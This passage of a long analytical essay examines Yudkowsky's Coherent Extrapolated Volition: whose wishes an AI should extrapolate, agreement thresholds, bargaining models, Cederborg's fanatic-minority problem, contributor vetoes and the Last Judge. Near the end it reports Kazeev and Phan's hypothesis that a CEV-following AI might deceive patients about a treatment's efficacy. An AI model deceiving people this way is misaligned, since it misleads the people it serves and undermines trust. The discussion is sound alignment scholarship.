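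In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky had considered weighting people by wisdom and kindness, but disliked the idea. If the programmers define wisdom, he wrote, they are "taking over the world by proxy". He added that if our best people are not good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone. The first point did not persuade Phlebas, who thought Al-Qaeda programmers should consult all of humanity rather than a group of fanatics, but felt able to judge that the fanatics were worse than humanity as a whole and the laureates better.

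This is where the two really disagree. The values Phlebas wanted to save would survive extrapolation in a small group, and most of humanity might not share them, so they meet the definition of an idiosyncrasy. Phlebas was arguing that some idiosyncrasies are worth imposing. A test based on agreement can't allow for such exceptions, and anyone who adds them must already know which values are good.

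### Whether extrapolation brings people together

Phlebas and Yudkowsky both expected extrapolation to reduce disagreement. Stuart Armstrong argued the opposite in a LessWrong post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*. He imagined a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian (who wants as much happiness in the world as possible), a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their beliefs are a poor guide to their daily behaviour, since any of them might be kind or rude to a neighbour, but a better guide to how they would vote or give to charity. If each had complete power to redesign the universe, their beliefs would be the best guide to what they would do, and almost every one of their ideal universes would be hell for the others.

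Armstrong explained this by distinguishing "near" thinking, about concrete situations, from "far" thinking, about distant and untested ideals. In concrete situations, other people and practical limits keep everyone's behaviour similar. He expected far thinking to dominate when the AI works out what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. He therefore expected people to agree less the more the AI extrapolated. He suggested reversing the order, so that the AI would first find the wishes that people share now and then extrapolate only those.

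Looking for agreement first can miss goals that people share, since many people now disagree because some of them are wrong about the facts. Suppose Fred wants box A and his wife wants box B, but both simply want the diamond that is in one of the boxes. An AI that looked for agreement first would find none.

A commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that the AI would not ask people about their ideals in the abstract. It would model a fundamentalist who expected the same consequences from each action as the AI did, rather than one who had been told that God doesn't exist and was screaming that this is false. This would mostly remove far thinking, except where it applied to "particular, concrete, lived-in scenarios". When asked whether this had always been the plan, he said he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly at the time and was still unsure how to balance people's stated decisions against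 their urges.

The answer works well for ideals that people hold only because they haven't looked at them closely. A Marxist who could foresee daily life in his planned economy, including the queues, might plan it differently. The answer works less well for someone who foresees everything accurately and likes it, such as a believer who pictures in detail a world where everyone has to worship as he does and finds it beautiful.

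Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to increase agreement mainly by correcting people's mistakes and weakening impulses they regret. If the AI still found too little agreement, he would allow it to extrapolate further, until people's medium-distance wishes cohered, and then to try one other order of evaluation before giving up. Extrapolating further would help only if it increased agreement. If Armstrong is right, it would increase disagreement, and the AI should stop early instead.

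One commenter on Armstrong's post thought that widely differing ideals need not matter, because people could compromise on a joint plan and have cooperated more and more over history. Another objected that CEV is an algorithm and does not continue historical trends by itself. Readers of Phlebas's post had a similar argument. One said that nearly everyone wants security, friendship and freedom, and that fanatics are mistaken only about how to get them. Another refused to assume this, since "the universe is just not that convenient".

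Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They reject the idea that a society has a deep, perhaps hidden, common objective that everyone's better self would endorse. That idea, which they trace partly to Yudkowsky's essay, implies that all disagreement comes from misunderstanding. They believe societies work despite disagreements "that cannot be argued away", because people who don't share goals have ways of settling conflicts, including laws, customs and a shared sense of what behaviour is appropriate. Trying to align everyone may do more harm than good, because one group may end up imposing its values on the others.

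This objection overstates Yudkowsky's view. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to discover, and he accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent. The objection does count against the hope that a broad base would agree on much. It also makes a narrow base look worse, because if there is no common goal to find, a small group that reaches agreement has found only its own.

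The theory also suggests that a broad base might agree on procedures. People with different goals often accept the same court or election. Extrapolated people might likewise endorse a way of settling disputes even when they could not endorse any particular settlement. Yudkowsky's initial dynamic also concerns procedure, since it is meant to determine which one they would want next. But Leibo and colleagues describe how existing societies hold together, and neither they nor anyone else has evidence about what people would want after decades of extra thought.

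### What people share now

Researchers can at least measure how much people agree today. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies around the world for moral judgements of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 cases where the accounts showed how people judged such behaviour, and the judgement was favourable in 961. The one exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance.

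This is about as much agreement as anyone could hope to find, but it may be less useful to an AI than it looks. The study examined whether people considered each behaviour good, not which should take priority when two conflict. Everyone may admire both loyalty to family and fairness to strangers and still disagree about whether an official should give his nephew a job. The accounts also describe what was normal in a society and often leave out people who dissented.

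The Moral Machine experiment did ask people to choose. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked them whom it should kill, for example two elderly pedestrians or two young passengers. The researchers varied the characters' age, sex, number and other features to see which affected the choice, and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

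The three clearest preferences were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Even these were far from unanimous. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, which means they favored the young in about three choices out of four. If each choice were a person with a full-strength wish, the toy score would be 0.745 − (2 × 0.255) = 0.235, which is above a threshold of zero but well below one of 0.5.

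The strength of the preferences also varied between regions. The researchers sorted countries into three broad clusters, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster with many East Asian countries. The visitors were volunteers with internet access, and many were young men, so the results may not represent even their own countries.

Neither study examined extrapolated values. With more knowledge and thought, people might come to agree on whom the car should spare, or people who all respect property might come to disagree about who should own the stars. Still, the results fit the first part of Armstrong's argument. People agree most about everyday conduct and less when they have to rank one good thing against another. Neither study asked them how they would redesign the universe.

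## What happens to questions on which there is no agreement

If people still disagreed, even after extrapolation, about whom a car should spare, the AI would be meant to leave the choice to them. On Arbital, Yudkowsky treats disagreement on particular questions as normal, but disagreement about everything as a bad sign. If the AI reported that people did not even agree on whether to be turned into paperclips, the programmers should rethink their definition of extrapolated volition.

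### Leaving a question open

An AI can leave a question unresolved and still help. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits these choices, so nobody can say which topping this person wants most. An AI could still let them choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

Some questions are open because people have not made up their minds. Yudkowsky expected parts of the future to depend on decisions that humanity had not yet made, and he wanted the AI to "leave options open, waiting for our decision". He later described this as holding "satisficing avenues open", where "satisficing" means good enough, though perhaps not the best. If people come to agree later, the AI can act then. He guessed that in the meantime people would want it to give civilisation emergency first aid without doing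 humanity's work for it. If the whole extrapolation is so chaotic that the AI has to stop, he wanted the failure to be visible and harmless.

Leaving a question alone can conflict with keeping its options open. Suppose half of humanity wants cities on the side of the Moon that faces Earth, and the other half wants it left as it is. If the AI does nothing, the builders go ahead, and nobody can then restore the old Moon. To keep both options available, the AI would have to stop the builders, which gives their opponents what they want for as long as the disagreement lasts. Yudkowsky's wording favours keeping options open, but doing so uses the AI's power and would therefore need some agreement. It might not need much, because he requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

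### Searching for a definition that works

Programmers who disliked the AI's silence could keep changing the definition of what people want until the AI found some agreement. Yudkowsky allowed a few such attempts, provided that the programmers searched only for agreement and stopped at a definition that worked well enough. A human judge would also have to check that the answer made sense.

Yudkowsky had good reason not to want the definition that produces the most agreement, because it might ignore the differences between people. In an extreme case, the AI could replace everyone with copies of the same ideal person, who would agree about everything.

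Yudkowsky was stricter about programmers who reject a result and try again. He called it gerrymandering if they searched through acceptable definitions for one that suited them especially well. He would allow about three tries, or 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, and choosing among n definitions gives log₂ n bits. Sixteen definitions, which he thought far too many, would give the programmers four bits. If those definitions happened to cover every combination of answers to four yes-or-no questions, the programmers could settle all four as they liked. Their idiosyncrasies would then shape the future, even though each definition by itself consulted everyone fairly.

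Some of the fallbacks he suggested after a failed first try would weaken the agreement test itself. One was to extrapolate from an "idealized generic human", which would leave the AI with only one person and nobody to compare them with. Another was to extrapolate from an imaginary civilisation of genetically varied people who were all exceptionally nice. That would keep some variety, but the programmers would have to decide what counts as nice.

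Limits on repeated searching do little to restrain programmers who extrapolate the volition of a uniform group, because they will probably find plenty of agreement on the first attempt.

### Whether silence protects a minority

Commenters in a forum discussion of CEV argued that an AI's inaction can be deadly. If the AI finds no agreement on whether to protect an unpopular minority, it will not intervene even when the majority tries to kill them. On this argument, the AI has to take some position on the minority's safety, because having none leaves the outcome to whoever is stronger.

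The toy rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of humanity and fully wants protection from expulsion, another 8% fully wants to expel it, and nobody else cares. With opposition counted double, the proposal to protect the minority scores 0.05 − 0.16 = −0.11, and the proposal to expel it scores 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02. Both scores are negative, so the AI neither expels the minority nor protects it from the larger group that wants to expel it.

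One reply is that preventing harm should need less agreement than causing something to happen. But a proposal with a negative score would fail even with a lower threshold, and protection would score above zero only if fewer than 2.5% of humanity wanted the expulsion. The extra weight on opposition, which is meant to make the AI cautious, also makes both proposals more likely to fail.

A more promising reply in the same discussion was that the AI might protect the minority as a side effect of another decision. Suppose the AI considers a ban on expelling anyone from their home. The 87% who had no opinion about this minority might support the ban for their own sake. If everyone except the hostile 8% fully supports the ban, and the 8% fully opposes it, the ban scores 0.92 − 0.16 = 0.76. The minority is safe under the general proposal but not under the specific one, although nobody's wishes have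 changed. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the AI divides the future into questions, and Yudkowsky's essay gives no rule for this.

Silence also preserves conditions that nobody chose, such as ageing and death, which Yudkowsky described as a current "background rule" of the world.

### Who decides what the AI leaves open

When the AI does not act, the decision stays with whoever has the power to make it. The person eating a pizza chooses the toppings, and voters, a court or an army may decide a country's borders.

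A broad base leaves more questions unsettled by the AI, since more people disagree. But it can also include people outside a conflict who want a general rule. Suppose the base is everyone in Belfast, and Catholics and Protestants each want to drive the other out. The AI will not expel anyone, but it also will not protect either side if the other fully opposes that protection. Both sides could go on trying to expel each other without the AI's help. If the base is everyone in the world, billions of people with no part in the conflict would probably support a ban on driving people from their homes.

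With a narrow base, outsiders keep control of a question only when the insiders happen to disagree about it. Suppose the twelve friends all want the Moon covered in cities but can't agree on what music people should play there. The AI builds the cities without giving the rest of humanity a say, but leaves everyone free to choose the music. Outsiders may not be safe even where the insiders disagree. If a Catholic-only base splits over expelling the Protestants, the AI won't act against the Protestants, but it won't protect them either.

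### Bargaining instead of silence

Arbital suggests another way to treat disagreement. If the two people who ask for juice have no favourite in common, you would find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and then "flip a coin or something" to decide who wins. Both then get a drink they can at least tolerate.

For larger groups, Arbital points to a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) for a different problem, which is what one person should do when unsure which moral theory is correct. In the model, each theory gets delegates in a parliament in proportion to the probability that it is true. The delegates trade support and then vote. If you give 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism, the parliament will mostly let you act in your own interest. But the utilitarian delegates can give way on small matters in return for what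 they care about most, so you might live selfishly but donate part of your income to reducing the risk of human extinction.

Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to bargain, because they would win every vote. So Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. The delegates therefore bargain as if every vote mattered, but an option with little support can't win by chance.

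Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the model further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, arguing that the lottery gives everyone a reason to bargain with even small minorities, since any vote for a terrible option gives that option some chance of winning. The lottery also encourages good compromises. In the Moon case, each half of humanity would have a 50% chance of getting its way. If both would be 90% as happy with cities built only on the far side, where nobody on Earth could see them, both should vote for that.

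To apply the model to CEV, the AI gives each person a delegate who represents that person's extrapolated wishes. The delegates bargain under the same pretence that a lottery will decide the outcome. Drawing one vote at random is sometimes called "random dictator", because one voter decides for everyone. Newberry and Ord thought the name misleading for their version, since the chosen vote may be for a compromise. But if the delegates reach no compromise, they expect one delegate's own preference to decide for everyone, and this expectation affects every deal they make.

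*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) explains that the outcome of a bargain depends heavily on the disagreement point, meaning what would happen if the parties failed to agree. No party will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than that, and a party that would lose little if the talks failed can hold out for better terms.

### What one per cent can demand

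Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed what happens when some delegates represent people who want others to suffer. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and that year added a note with a simple numerical version of it to the Arbital page.

Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves, and the other 99% would create a heaven. For the 99%, heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0, and hell is worth −100. If the delegates fail to agree, the 99% expect

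(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99% would accept a deal that gave the 1% every resource in the universe, provided that the 1% did not use them to create hell. As Yudkowsky put it, the 1% "can steal the entire future".

More generally, if a share f of people would create hell, and hell is h times as bad as heaven is good, the expected value for everyone else without a deal is (1 − f) − fh. The table gives this value for different cases.

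| Share who would create hell | Hell 100 times as bad | Hell 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | −9 |
| 1% | −0.01 | −99 |

When the value is well below zero, the majority would accept something much worse than nothing. In Cederborg's example, a tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They will trade a small chance of this maximum punishment for a near certainty of a lesser one. Most heretics agree to vote for the lesser punishment because, by their own standards, it is better than risking the maximum. The lesser punishment could still be horrific. Cederborg imagines the AI creating vast numbers of minds for each heretic to care about, then torturing those minds for 10¹⁵ years. The only limit is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse to use as the maximum.

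This deal requires the two sides to value the punishments differently. Suppose the fanatics are 1% of people and think the lesser punishment is half as good as the maximum. They would rather have it for certain than a 1% chance of the maximum. If the heretics think the lesser punishment is a thousandth as bad as the maximum, they also prefer the deal. But if both sides measured punishment on the same scale, and heaven hardly mattered by comparison, any lesser punishment harsh enough to satisfy the fanatics would be too harsh for the heretics to accept. Yudkowsky's version avoids this problem because the 1% can accept resources as compensation.

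A ban on blackmail would not solve the problem, because Cederborg's fanatics sincerely want heretics to suffer. Their delegates would vote for maximum punishment even if nobody offered them anything to stop. Bostrom wanted such a ban, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, but he had no full definition of what to forbid.

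Newberry and Ord argued that their parliament resists fanaticism because a theory can't gain influence just by claiming that more is at stake. The fanatics get around this safeguard because their power comes from how much is at stake for everyone else.

Under the agreement test, the same 1% would fail. If the other 99% fully opposed the creation of hell, the proposal would score 0.01 − (2 × 0.99) = −1.97. Opposition blocks a wish under the agreement test, but in a bargain, the more others oppose a wish, the more they will concede to stop it. Bargaining therefore gives every idiosyncratic value some influence, and may give the cruellest values the most. A sadist can demand far more than a harmless eccentric who wants green shoes banned, because a tiny chance of a shoe ban worries nobody.

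Including more people no longer dilutes such wishes either. If 1% of people were sadists, an AI that counted everyone alive would certainly include sadists, about eighty million of them. A group of twelve people chosen independently would include at least one only about 11% of the time. But a lone sadist among twelve would hold a twelfth of the votes, and the others would settle for getting nothing at all if hell was more than 11 times as bad as heaven was good. One reader of Cederborg's post thought that the problem could arise even among five people bargaining over cake and spankings, if one of them was sadistic.

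Changing the disagreement point would remove the threat, but the obvious alternatives also have problems. Cederborg notes that if the delegates stopped believing in the lottery, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention "doing nothing" as another disagreement point for moral theories. With that starting point, the 99% would refuse any deal they considered worse than having no AI, but everyone else could do the same. A fanatic who thought an AI that spared heretics was worse than no AI could veto every proposal, which would bring back the paralysis of a unanimity rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider starting from the worst available outcome for each party. That would be even worse here, because the starting point for most people would be hell.

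Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator starting point. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, perhaps including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He did not propose another starting point in the note.

### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg traced the problem to how the AI adopts preferences about a particular person, say Steve. In a group of billions, Steve has almost no influence over which of other people's preferences about him the AI adopts. Cederborg's solution is for the AI to ignore any preference about Steve unless it counts as concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule protects everyone else in the group.

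This rule removes the fanatics' wish before the bargaining starts, because heretics would not approve of that wish and it isn't concern for their well-being in any ordinary sense. The delegates then have no maximum punishment to fear, so they have no reason to vote for a lesser one. The rule would also stop a faction from getting green shoes banned while most people were indifferent, since those who wear them would object to a wish about what they may wear.

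But it is hard to say which wishes are "about" somebody. A wish to protect animals is also a wish to restrain the people who would hurt them. If those people can have it ignored, animal-rights activists lose the protection promised to them on Arbital. The exception for well-being may instead allow too many wishes to count. A missionary who wants to save Steve's soul is concerned for Steve's well-being as the missionary understands it. Cederborg offers the rule as a description of many possible designs, and these questions would have to be settled differently in each.

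Cederborg draws a wider conclusion than the one Yudkowsky accepted. He argues that every AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV, denies individuals this kind of control and is therefore dangerous to them. The agreement test stops the fanatical 1%, but it would not stop 99% of people from agreeing on something terrible for Steve.

Yudkowsky had considered a similar demand in 2004. A reader who objected to majority rule said that minorities should have power "not over me, but over themselves". Yudkowsky refused because nobody could undo the choice later, just as nobody could undo a choice to run everyone's volition separately. He wanted extrapolated humanity to decide whether to grant such control. Cederborg wants each person to have that control from the start, because the people deciding may include those who want to hurt Steve.

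Cederborg's rule covers only the individuals whose wishes the AI consults. If the AI consults only the Catholics of Belfast, the rule doesn't cover the Protestants they might wish to expel, so nobody's disapproval can remove that wish. The rule also doesn't protect the artificial people whom Yudkowsky's selfish majority might create and torture, unless the AI consults them too.

The programmers could extend the rule to outsiders. The AI would still carry out only the insiders' wishes, but it would discard any wish about an outsider that the outsider would not approve of, unless the wish showed concern for the outsider's well-being. A group of Nobel laureates could then offer everyone a cure for ageing but could not force anyone to live as a scientist. To apply the rule, however, the AI would have to model the minds of billions of outsiders to work out what they would approve of, which is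 much of the work that a narrow base was supposed to avoid. It could ask them instead, but it would learn their decisions rather than their volitions. Fred, for example, would refuse box B because he still believed that the diamond was in box A.

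## Safeguards outside the agreement test

### A group that widens itself

Programmers would not have to model billions of outsiders at the start if a small group would choose to include them later. In the LessWrong post *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, a reader asked why Yudkowsky did not have the AI look at him and infer his best idea for fulfilling humanity's wishes. If he sincerely wants everyone to have a say, the AI should find that wish in his volition.

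Arbital uses similar reasoning to leave the dead and nonhuman animals out of the base, and concedes that the argument could also support a base of only the people who contributed to the project. If these contributors are wrong, by their own standards, to include everyone, doing so from the start would lock in the mistake. If they are right, their extrapolated volitions will include everyone anyway.

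Arbital's reply is mainly practical. Living people can object to being left out, withdraw their support or fight for control, while the dead and other animals cannot. Alice is also unlikely to persuade Carol and Dennis that justice requires the AI to extrapolate her alone rather than Bob, unless they think her wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are. Promising to include them later would not help much, because they can't tell whether her extrapolated self would keep the promise.

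Some groups would not agree to share control. Suppose 80% of humanity, after extrapolation, would want to share control with everyone. Under the two-thirds rule, a base that included everyone would always agree to share it. According to the beta-binomial model used earlier, a base of twelve people whose views have a correlation of 0.5 would agree only about 78% of the time. In the remaining cases, the twelve would keep control, and nobody outside the group could stop them.

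Choosing unusually caring members would improve these odds, but it would do less to ensure that they consulted other people well. The group would still have to decide who counts as a person, whether everyone gets equal weight, how far to extrapolate people's wishes, how much agreement to require and which wishes to ignore. Even with only two options for each choice, the group could honestly describe any of 32 procedures as consulting everyone. For example, ancient Athenians who sincerely wanted to consult more people than just warriors might include every citizen without thinking of women or slaves.

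These choices can decide the result. Suppose 75% of humanity fully supports a proposal and 25% fully opposes it. With opposition counted double, the score is 0.25, so the AI acts if the group set the threshold at 0 but not if it chose 0.5. Nobody outside the group has tested its idea of fair consultation. Yudkowsky wrote that even programmers who base an AI on all humanity are making a decision when they hand decisions to humanity.

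Programmers who start with a broad base are less wise than an extrapolated group would be, but they have to make the same choices about procedure before anyone knows the results. The extrapolated group would know whatever the AI knows, so it could foresee which procedure would lead humanity to the future the group already prefers. For example, twelve friends who want the Moon covered in cities could widen the base and still pick the agreement threshold that gets the cities built.

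### A small group as a check

A small group can also judge a result that it did not write. Arbital proposes this as a response to the "selfish bastards" problem, in which the selfish 90% described earlier would accept a world where they could create artificial people and hurt them. The people worried about this are Fred, who pays for the project; Grace, who works on it; and Evelyn, who has decided not to oppose it.

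In this scenario, the usual reasons for sharing control fail. Being fair to the majority would be unfair to the artificial people. The project would not betray its supporters, because the majority neither supported it nor gave it permission. Fred, Evelyn and Grace also can't defer to the majority on the grounds that it is wiser, or outweigh it by objecting strongly.

They could take over the world to prevent this, but then they would be doing what CEV was designed to avoid. Arbital suggests a procedure that gives them less power:

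1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth and works out what they want, without acting on it yet. If any extrapolated person worries about the coming check, the AI deletes the worry and extrapolates them without it.
2. The AI extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and asks whether everyone's result may go ahead. They can say only yes or no. The AI removes any thought of what they might gain by refusing, so that they consider only whether the result is too horrible to allow.
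3. If they say yes, the AI carries out the result.
4. If they say no, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would not bother to extrapolate others' volitions or care about their welfare.
5. The contributors vote on this fallback in the same way, and the AI carries it out if they say yes.
6. If they say no again, the AI shuts down safely and people rethink what to do.

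Arbital defends the exclusion in step 4 as a kind of poetic justice, because someone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others can't reasonably complain when others leave that part of him out. It defends the shutdown in step 6 on the grounds that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built.

The exclusion would remove people who are indifferent to others, such as a selfish emperor, but not people whose care for others is misguided. A Greek who thought a glorious death was the best thing that could happen to anyone might still be included, because he cares about other people's welfare as he understands it.

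The contributors are probably a narrow group, and giving some of them more weight makes it narrower. Suppose Fred's money gives him half the total weight and fifty employees have 1% each. Even if all 51 judged independently, their weighted average would vary as much as an unweighted average of about four people's judgments, since 1 / (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²) is about 3.9. Any similarity between their judgments would lower that number further.

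### Why a veto carries so little

A yes-or-no vote carries at most one bit of influence. If the whole future depended on twenty yes-or-no questions, there would be about a million possible combinations of answers. A group that writes the AI's goal could choose any of them, which takes 20 bits. A group with a veto could only accept the combination that humanity had chosen or do without the AI. The vote carries less than one bit if the group is likely to accept. If it rejects one result in ten, for example, its vote carries about 0.47 bits on average.

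After the two votes in Arbital's process, the AI carries out everyone's result, carries out the fallback, or shuts down. These three outcomes amount to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which happens to match the influence Yudkowsky would allow programmers who try up to three definitions. If the programmers may also give up after the third, they have four outcomes to choose from, or 2 bits.

| What the group may do | Possible outcomes | Most influence, in bits |
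|---|---|---|
| Veto one result | 2 | 1 |
| Vote in Arbital's process | 3 | 1.6 |
| Try three definitions, then give up | 4 | 2 |
| Answer all twenty questions itself | about 1 million | 20 |

These figures hold only if the veto doesn't affect what people propose. Suppose the contributors were warriors who would reject any future without wars, and everyone else knew it. Humanity might agree to include some wars to keep the other things the AI could offer. The warriors would still have only a yes-or-no vote, but the threat of a veto would have changed the result. This is why, in step 1, the AI deletes people's worries about the check. Removing the contributors' thoughts of gain in step 2 also stops them from rejecting a tolerable result in the hope of a better one.

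A group that can use a veto repeatedly can also steer the outcome. Suppose 1% of plausible definitions of volition would lead humanity to choose a future with glorious deaths, and the warriors reject every other result. They would get that future about 3% of the time with three tries, 15% with sixteen and 87% with two hundred. This is a good reason for Yudkowsky's limit of three tries.

The number of bits measures how precisely a group can choose, not how much is at stake. A one-bit veto, for example, might still leave eight billion people to grow old and die.

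### The Last Judge

In 2004 Yudkowsky considered a simpler check, in which one person looks at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acts and approves or rejects it. He called this person the Last Judge and suggested choosing someone for their tolerance and broad-mindedness. He was unsure whether a judge would be necessary and warned that setting one up safely would be difficult.

He thought this kind of veto was legitimate, although he forbade programmers to adjust a running CEV: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In his view, programmers who adjust the outcome are taking over the world, but anyone may refuse to join a project or stop work they have begun.

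Arbital describes an extreme way to limit the judge's answer to one bit. The judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so the programmers learn that the judge rejected the outcome but not why. This prevents them from tailoring the next attempt to the judge's tastes, but also from finding out what needs fixing. Looking at the outcome could be dangerous, because the simulated future might contain things that take over the mind of anyone who sees them.

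The contributors in Arbital's process vote as their extrapolated selves, but the judge is a present-day person. The AI extrapolates the contributors by the same method as everyone else, so a flaw in the method might lead both groups to approve something terrible. The judge might notice, because the AI has not extrapolated the judge's mind.

But a present-day judge also has the prejudices of their time. Yudkowsky imagined Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law imposed on every state the view that black people are people. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. Yudkowsky thought that, because things would get better, something about humanity's future was guaranteed to horrify us too.

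A judge may also approve something that deserves rejection. Cederborg argued in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023) that having a judge does not make it less urgent to work out what goal an AI should have. In his view, nobody can reliably tell a good goal from one that would lead to something far worse than extinction if the AI achieved it. If a judge recognises nine out of ten terrible outcomes and the programmers' method produces only terrible outcomes, one will get past the judge 10% of the time with a single try and 27% with three. Extra tries therefore increase the risk of approving a bad outcome as well as the group's power to steer.

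### The Greeks look at the future

Arbital returns to the ancient Greeks to illustrate the difficulty. They build a CEV mechanism, look at the result before running it, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat. If they can override the result, they may lose the benefit of having built the mechanism. If they refuse on principle to look, they might miss a fault that turns their world into paperclips.

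In this example, the actual Greeks look at the result. In Arbital's contributor check, the AI would instead ask their extrapolated selves, who might no longer want glorious deaths and would then approve a peaceful future. Even if they still wanted glorious deaths, they might approve it, because the question is whether the future is too horrible to allow, and they could find peace dull or shameful but still tolerable.

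If the Greeks did find it intolerable, they would vote no. The AI would then prepare the fallback, but leaving out people's indifference to others is unlikely to make humanity want more battles. The Greeks would vote no again, and the AI would shut down without anyone having to die in battle. Three hundred warriors could get their wish at once if they were the whole base, because nobody in it would disagree, but as a check they could get it only if humanity chose it first. Their veto would be just as idiosyncratic as their goal, but a mistaken veto would only stop the AI.

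The pass rates calculated earlier also give the chance of a wrongful stop. If 10% of humanity would find a good result intolerable, and rejecting it takes two thirds of twelve contributors, twelve independent contributors would almost never reject it, but twelve who are alike would reject it about 5.8% of the time. A single random judge would reject it 10% of the time. Arbital doesn't say how the AI should count votes if the contributors disagree. Letting any one of them block the result would make wrongful stops more common.

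Yudkowsky wrote that saying no before the AI is irrevocably in motion would leave humanity no worse off. This is true at the moment of refusal, but humanity may end up worse off later, because stopping gives less careful projects more time. Elsewhere in the essay, he suggested that it might be better to try another definition than to "give up and let humanity perish".

He was therefore wary of other people's vetoes. He would advise the al-Qaeda programmers to surround a Last Judge with safeguards, because they might be tempted to meddle if they discovered that everyone would end up an atheist. He preferred that they go on expecting Islam to triumph.

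### Limits that no agreement can override

A veto doesn't protect outsiders if the people who hold it share the quirk. If the base consists only of Catholics in Belfast and the judge is another Catholic from the same circle, they may all approve of expelling the Protestants. A fixed rule against driving people from their homes would prevent this, however strongly the base agreed.

Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic. He argued that doing so would be taking over the world, and that the hypothetical al-Qaeda programmers would tell him so. He also doubted his own judgement, and expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get "at least three Wrong".

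If each of the ten rights had a 70% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were correct would be less than 3%. Writing the list would also give its author a great deal of influence. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten rights from a hundred candidates, so the author's choice carries about 44 bits of information, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no veto.

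Yudkowsky thought rights were important, but he wanted extrapolated humanity to write them. He guessed that the successor to the initial dynamic would contain a bill of rights, and that humanity might make it binding on every later system. He expected people to say afterwards that no vote should ever have been able to remove these rights.

However, his position is not entirely consistent. In reply to another question, he wrote that he would decline to help with certain things even if people coherently wanted them, and that he thought it proper for a CEV to decline too. He called this only one person's opinion. An AI could refuse something that people coherently wanted only if it had some limit that did not depend on their agreement.

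In *Position*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan argue for limits of this kind. They are concerned mainly with how developers train AI systems now, and they propose a "non-negotiable floor". The system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not break a constraint to do the task better, and if it can't do the task without breaking one, it refuses. These limits therefore err towards inaction, as a veto does.

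Kazeev and Phan object to CEV because an AI following it would deceive people if it concluded that extrapolated humanity endorsed the deception. This could happen for kind reasons. For example, exaggerating how well a treatment works can make patients more likely to keep taking it, so an AI that cared only about results might learn to exaggerate. They would forbid such deception whatever extrapolated humanity wanted.

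They also respond to the charge that their floor is just a set of Western values. They accept that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but argue that people can check each part against something other than popular opinion. The facts show whether a claim is accurate, and outcomes show whether advice was competent. Honesty depends on whether the system's statements match what it represents as true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably and impersonally. They think achieving almost any set of goals requires these things.

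This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry. People with very different values can score the same forecast and get the same result, so the writers' peculiarities have less influence than they would in a list of rights. A shorter list also leaves less room for error, although at Yudkowsky's rate of three mistakes in ten, all three constraints would be right only about a third of the time. The strictness of the floor still depends partly on local custom. Kazeev and Phan accept that absolute honesty is unrealistic and would settle for a standard higher than the surrounding society's. For instance, they would let an AI write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

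The floor does much less to filter idiosyncratic goals, because it mostly restricts how an AI pursues a goal that its users have chosen. If the users are three hundred warriors who want glorious deaths, the AI could tell them the truth about their chances, obey Greek law and still competently help them die. A Catholic base could expel Belfast's Protestants under a published law that officials applied to every Protestant in the same way. Kazeev and Phan say that their commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence, but that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark. Their standards do not clearly forbid a cruel practice that is legal and that nobody lies about.

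A rule that forbids certain goals has to say which goals are wrong, so it depends more on its writers' values than a rule that does not. A fixed limit of any kind filters out a group's quirk only if the people who wrote the limit did not share the quirk. For example, a rule against expulsion would protect Protestants from a Catholic group that wanted to expel them, but that group would be unlikely to write one.

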